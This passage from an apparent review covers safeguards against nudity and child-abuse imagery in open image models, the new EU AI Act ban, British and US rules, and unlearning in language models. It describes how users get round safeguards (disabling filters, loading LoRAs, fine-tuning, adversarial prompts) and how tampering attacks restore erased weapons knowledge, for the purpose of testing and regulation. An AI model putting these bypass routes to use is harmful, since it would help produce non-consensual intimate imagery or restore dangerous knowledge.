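Cinder's further tests suggested that standard moderation filters would remove nearly all the remaining vulnerabilities, but only where someone runs them. Three of the five models have a non-commercial licence. The other two, both versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, have the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters. These two are among the models best suited to home computers, so many users may have only the protection in the weights.

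### Testing for imagery that is illegal to make

Testing a model for CSAM raises a legal problem that other targets don't, because a successful test produces an image that may be a crime to create or keep. Creţu's group therefore used a harmless substitute. The new EU ban makes an exception where national law recognises a defence for people who act with a legal right. The law's explanatory text includes legitimate compliance testing in this exception. So a company has to check the criminal law of every country where it tests, and should do so before testing starts.

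Developers can reduce the need for such tests by measuring separately whether a model draws adult nudity and whether it draws children, without ever asking for both. A model that can't draw realistic nudity, even after harmless fine-tuning, lacks one of the two abilities it would combine to make abuse imagery. This evidence is indirect and would miss abuse imagery without nudity, but collecting it doesn't require anyone to produce abuse imagery.

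Much of the industry's practice follows Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse. In 2024, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Stability AI adopted its "Safety by Design" principles. They committed to removing abuse imagery from training data, evaluating models for child safety before release, and continuing to respond to abuse afterwards. Black Forest Labs says it follows Thorn's recommendations, among others. These commitments are voluntary, so their value depends on whether companies publish results that outsiders can check.

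### What hosting sites remove

Most people who want an open model or a LoRA download it from a hosting site, which can delete files meant for abuse. Black Forest Labs says that Hugging Face and Civitai keep improving their moderation of such files, including LoRAs intended for NCII. Deleting the files makes abuse less convenient but doesn't affect copies people already have.

General editing tools are harder to deal with. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. Seven of the top nine complied with a plain request to undress a woman, and only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation.

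These findings don't contradict the claim about better moderation, because a tool can lack safeguards without being made for abuse. The tools, which Hugging Face calls Spaces, run on its own cloud service, so it could require them to filter uploads and finished pictures, as a closed service does. For files that users download and run elsewhere, it can only decide whether to offer them.

### The EU ban

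Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make either kind of imagery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) introduced the ban by adding two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The European Parliament had approved the package in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Point (ba) concerns realistic pictures, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material as an earlier EU directive defines it. This point applies regardless of consent and also covers wholly synthetic material.

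Paragraph 1a limits both bans. A company may not offer a system in the EU if making such material is its intended purpose. It also may not offer a general-purpose system if two conditions hold together:

- The forbidden output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users can get it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that output and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

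Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who gets a forbidden picture by accident doesn't, and neither does someone who uses a poorly protected generator to draw landscapes.

Developers can use the regulation's explanatory text as a specification of what to remove. It lists the body parts that count as intimate and defines realism by how believable the person looks, even if the scene is fantastical. The ban therefore covers a lifelike image of a naked minister riding a dragon, with no general exception for satire, but it doesn't cover a cartoon of the same minister. Nude pictures that don't depict an identifiable person remain lawful, as do edits of an existing intimate picture that don't increase the exposure or change the sexual activity, such as adjusting its brightness.

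A program can check only part of this specification. It can detect intimate parts and judge whether a picture is realistic, though it will make some errors. But whether someone is identifiable may depend on the viewer, and a program can't determine consent from the image. A developer who wants to comply through the weights alone will therefore have to suppress realistic nudity in general, including much that the law permits. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, warns of such overblocking, because a company facing enormous fines would rather refuse too much. The warning is plausible, but it applies more to the permitted nudes that artists might want than to edits of strangers' photographs, where a strict rule does little harm.

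National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The higher figure applies to large companies and, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the lower one applies to small and medium-sized companies. A nudifier with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €70,000, which is a weak deterrent for a business run from outside Europe. On the day the ban began, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy.

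The European Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudifiers off their services. Making these sites harder to find may do more than fines that their owners can ignore. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

### British and American rules

In Britain, making or supplying a tool for fake intimate images can be a criminal offence. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on the new offences in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. These offences can apply to the person behind a tool, whereas the EU's main sanction is a fine on a company.

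The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, but doesn't regulate the generator. It also requires platforms to remove such pictures within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain now has a 48-hour rule too, while the EU has no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues note.

Removal deadlines and rules about tools complement each other. A removal deadline helps someone whose picture is already circulating, but the victim usually has to find it first. A rule about tools can act earlier, but it does nothing about pictures made with a model that someone downloaded years ago.

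### Which safeguards could satisfy the EU test for downloadable weights?

The ban applies to AI systems, and a file of weights is only part of one. Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights site, thinks it isn't obvious that publishing weights alone falls under the ban. But he argues that someone who fine-tunes an open model or makes a LoRA to undress people becomes the provider of a prohibited system. Köver reports that anyone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result. The regulation mentions open-source releases when it discusses how providers should correct misuse, so its drafters evidently expected the ban to cover some openly released systems. A cautious developer should assume that a model released with working software is covered too.

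Much then depends on what counts as a significant technical modification. Switching off a safety checker with a single setting almost certainly doesn't, and fine-tuning on a large new collection of nude pictures probably does. Loading someone else's LoRA falls in between, because it changes how the model behaves but can take less than a minute. If the final guidelines treat loading a LoRA as a minor step, developers will have to test their models with common LoRAs. Otherwise, most of the responsibility will pass to the people who make and share them.

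The safeguards must also match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the forbidden output. The table applies this standard to the main options for models that people run themselves. The last column is a judgement, since no authority or court has yet ruled on this.

| Safeguard | Effect when someone uploads a photograph | How a user gets round it | Likely value under the EU test |
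|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing people's names | Almost none | Uploading a picture | Very low |
| Filtering nudity from the training data | The model has learned less about what to add | Fine-tuning, sometimes even on harmless pictures | Useful, but not enough alone |
| Fine-tuning that suppresses nudity for prompts and uploads | The model resists the edit itself | Adversarial inputs, further training or a LoRA | Probably the central measure |
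| A separate filter on uploads and results | Strong while it runs | Switching it off | High on a hosted service, low for a download |
| A licence that forbids abuse and requires filters | None on the picture | Ignoring it | Helps against companies, hardly against individuals |

A developer releasing downloadable weights could make the strongest case for safety today by combining filtered data with suppression that covers edits of uploaded pictures, much as Black Forest Labs did. Editing only the cross-attention, as UCE does, would be hard to defend because it changes only how the model processes words.

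The developer would also need evidence that the suppression lasts. A sensible test would use photographs of adult volunteers, try both plain and adversarial requests, and repeat everything with different schedulers and after training several LoRAs on harmless pictures. The volunteers' consent would make the test lawful under point (ba), which requires consent for the specific pictures. Using real people would also avoid a limitation of the test of nudifier sites, which used invented faces.

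The regulation sets no numerical limit on the failure rate, so how low it must be is an open question. If a safeguard fails 1% of the time, about 300 attempts would very likely produce at least one forbidden picture. At five seconds each, that takes about 25 minutes on a home computer, where there is no account to suspend. A failure rate that would be tolerable on a monitored service may therefore count as reproducible for open weights.

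AlgorithmWatch, a civil-society group that Köver cites, warned during the legislative process that holding developers liable for every possible misuse could cripple open research and leave the market to a few large corporations. The final text partly addresses this concern by requiring only measures that are reasonable for the particular system and the way its developer distributes it.

The duty to correct misuse is the hardest to meet after an open release, because the developer can't recall copies. The developer can replace the download with a better-protected version, ask hosting sites to delete abusive derivatives, and warn businesses that still run the old weights. But anyone who has the earlier file can keep using it, so the developer has to do most of the testing before the first download.

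## What image models teach about unlearning in language models

A language model trained on much of the web may have learned things that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. Unlearning means removing such knowledge from a trained model, and one method for it comes directly from image models. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) and names ESD as its inspiration. Two of ELM's four authors had also worked on ESD. The other parallels in this section are inferences from similar results.

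### From noise to next words

ESD moves a noise prediction away from the prediction for a concept. A language model instead gives a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word. ELM changes these probabilities with the help of two opening sentences. One, c−, presents the text as the work of an expert in bioweapons, and the other, c+, as the work of a novice. The training target for the next token x is

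P_target(x) ∝ P(x) · (P(x | c+) / P(x | c−))^η

where every probability also depends on the text so far. Taking logarithms gives log P(x) + η(log P(x | c+) − log P(x | c−)). This has the same form as ESD's target, with the novice sentence in place of the empty prompt.

Suppose only two next words are possible, a technical term and a vague word, and they are equally likely without an opening sentence. The term's probability is 80% after the expert sentence and 40% after the novice sentence. With η = 1, the term's weight is 0.5 × 0.4/0.8 = 0.25 and the vague word's is 0.5 × 0.6/0.2 = 1.5, so the term's probability falls to 14%. With η = 2, it falls to 3%. Gandikota's group use η = 500. At that strength, the formula as printed gives almost all the probability to the word with the highest ratio of novice-sentence probability to expert-sentence probability. This may be why ELM's answers on erased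 topics are sometimes fluent but make little sense.

ELM trains a LoRA in a few early layers to match this target on texts about the unwanted subject and to keep the old predictions on other texts. Smaller models also need training on sample answers, because otherwise they produce gibberish when asked about the subject.

The main test was WMDP, a set of four-choice questions related to dangerous weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 64.4% to 29.7%, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-32B from 82.7% to 33.1%. Both models lost only about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, though their accuracy also dropped slightly in harmless subjects close to the erased ones.

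Fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on the erased texts raised its biology score only to 42.2%, which suggested that ELM was fairly durable, but a broader test contradicted this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, including Gandikota, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and attacked the results in eleven ways. ELM lowered the biology score from 70% to 24%. The best adversarial prompt raised it to 38%, and the best attack that altered the model itself raised it to 71%, undoing the erasure completely. Six of the other methods ended between 57% and 67%. The eighth, TAR, ended at 36%, but its model could hardly write fluent text.

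### Removed facts come back together

When fine-tuning restores an unlearned fact, the model may have kept the fact or may have learned it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to tell the difference. They had the model unlearn facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of major 20th-century events, and divided these facts into five groups. They then retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth.

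The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. If these are 63% and 70%, the recovery rate is 90%. For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods tested, so the methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them.

Random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning, were easier to remove. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Tests that use freshly taught facts can therefore make a method look better than it is.

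The image counterpart is concept resurgence, where training a model on ten other celebrities brought back celebrities that had been erased from it. Plausibly, both kinds of removal suppress a whole category, and training on a few of its members lifts the suppression from the rest. The match isn't exact, because Deeb and Roger retrained on some of the removed facts, while the ten celebrities were not among those erased.

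Later work has not settled whether better methods can prevent this. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) also finds that unlearned models are fragile under retraining, and reports a method that is more resistant. But one of its two datasets, TOFU, consists of facts about invented authors, which a model has to be fine-tuned on before it can unlearn them. The improvement may be smaller for knowledge from pretraining.

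### Filtering lasts longer, but how much longer?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on data with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training collection. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They also resisted fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best methods applied after training could resist.

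Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered language models' scores on threat-related questions. In *No Safe Dose*, however, harmless fine-tuning weakened the effect of filtering in image models. O'Brien's group suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. This might explain the difference. By inference, nudity and violence in pictures are closer to general tendencies, because a generator can assemble them from harmless parts.

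Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien's group put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it, much as an image editor can use a face from an uploaded photograph. Circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this attack, but no defence worked when attackers both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model.

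The protection is also cheap to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 in computing. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and restoring the lost performance cost about $80 even for the largest model. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien's group think data may be the real obstacle, since producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. This obstacle hardly exists for image models, because anyone can find pictures of nudity or of a celebrity.

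Three later studies try to improve on filtering whole documents:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter single tokens, which removes as much medical knowledge with less harm to biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. With document filtering, the factor was about 30.
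- Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve some weights for the unwanted subject. Texts labelled as belonging to it change only those weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Texts that the labelling missed also tend to change mainly the reserved weights, so the method, SGTM, tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does.
- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter medical documents and then use some of them against the model. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step of gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting them.

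The table shows how many tokens of fine-tuning on the removed subject it took to match an unfiltered model. RMU is a common unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on unwanted text.

| | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, 1.03 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU alone | 13 million | – |
| Document filtering | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
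| Document filtering, then RMU | – | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | – | 0.23 million |
| SGTM | 92 million | – |
| DETER | – | 2.09 million |

The two figures for document filtering differ by a factor of more than 800 because the studies used different data, models and tests. Comparisons within a column are more informative. DETER multiplied the work by 20, but its 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model.

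DETER also suggests that image researchers could try combining gradient ascent with ordinary training. Gradient ascent on a finished image model came closest to making a concept improbable, but it badly damaged unrelated concepts. In DETER it did little general damage, perhaps because ordinary training continued alongside it and preserved useful predictions. The image studies described earlier did not test this combination.

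### Moving the good behaviour to a new network

Retraining on filtered data requires someone to label all of it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, offer a way to avoid this. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. But a network trained from random weights on the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

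A developer has no such perfect model to copy, but an unlearned one can take its place. Lee's group suppressed Korean with ordinary unlearning methods and trained a fresh network on the result. The fresh network was much harder to retrain than the unlearned model itself. To save computing, they also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is a weight of the unlearned model, N is random noise, and α and β set the amount of damage. With θ = 0.5, N = 0.3, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.218. The developer then trains the damaged network to match the unlearned model's predictions. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

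The results were weaker on a realistic task. When Lee's group applied the method to WMDP knowledge in Gemma 2 2B, the model became harder to retrain but lost 4.88% on MMLU, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little training, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the original model was trained on. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for a model that answers questions about pictures. Retraining on a fifth of the forgotten data raised its accuracy on forgotten content only from 29.3% to 30.6%.

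This suggests that a developer who plans to distil an image generator into a smaller or faster one should erase unwanted concepts before distilling. The benefit probably depends on starting the new network from random or heavily damaged weights, because the bilingual model that kept its old weights retained hidden knowledge of Korean.

### Where the comparison fails

A detector can check a picture for nudity, though imperfectly, because the relevant content is visible. Dangerous knowledge is harder to check for because a language model can paraphrase it, give it piece by piece or infer it from other facts, and a model with a search tool can look it up. Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for a detector. O'Brien's group found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they discarded every question that three other models could answer from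 the choices alone.

Facts also depend on each other in a way that styles don't. A model can lose Van Gogh's style and still draw any subject. The facts behind a dangerous experiment also support ordinary medicine, and someone may be able to reconstruct a missing fact from those that remain. Deeb and Roger's test avoids this problem by using facts that nobody could guess, but for the same reason it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

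Model size also matters. Friedrich's group could repeatedly retrain an image model with 1.2 billion parameters, more than the first Stable Diffusion had. A language model of that size is far less capable than the ones that worry governments, so language researchers have to extrapolate from small models. In the experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Maiwald's group, filtering removed more ability as models grew, but the largest had only three billion parameters.

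### Tests worth borrowing

Despite these differences, three practices from image erasure also apply to language models. The first is to test subjects close to the one removed. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, the loss rose by 0.59 on biology questions and by 0.16 on general subjects, so a general test alone would have missed most of the damage.

Testers should also vary the inputs. Deeb and Roger removed facts written as plain sentences and then tested for them with multiple-choice questions. A thorough test would add paraphrases, other languages, adversarial prompts, and prompts that contain part of the answer.

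Finally, they should train the model further, on harmless text as well as on part of the removed material, and give the original model the same training for comparison. One failed attempt to recover the material proves little, since Deeb and Roger defeated RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning, by trying many learning rates and training lengths. A company that keeps its weights private should run these tests too. In experiments by Che's group, fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best prompts did, so it gives a cautious estimate of what undiscovered prompts might recover.
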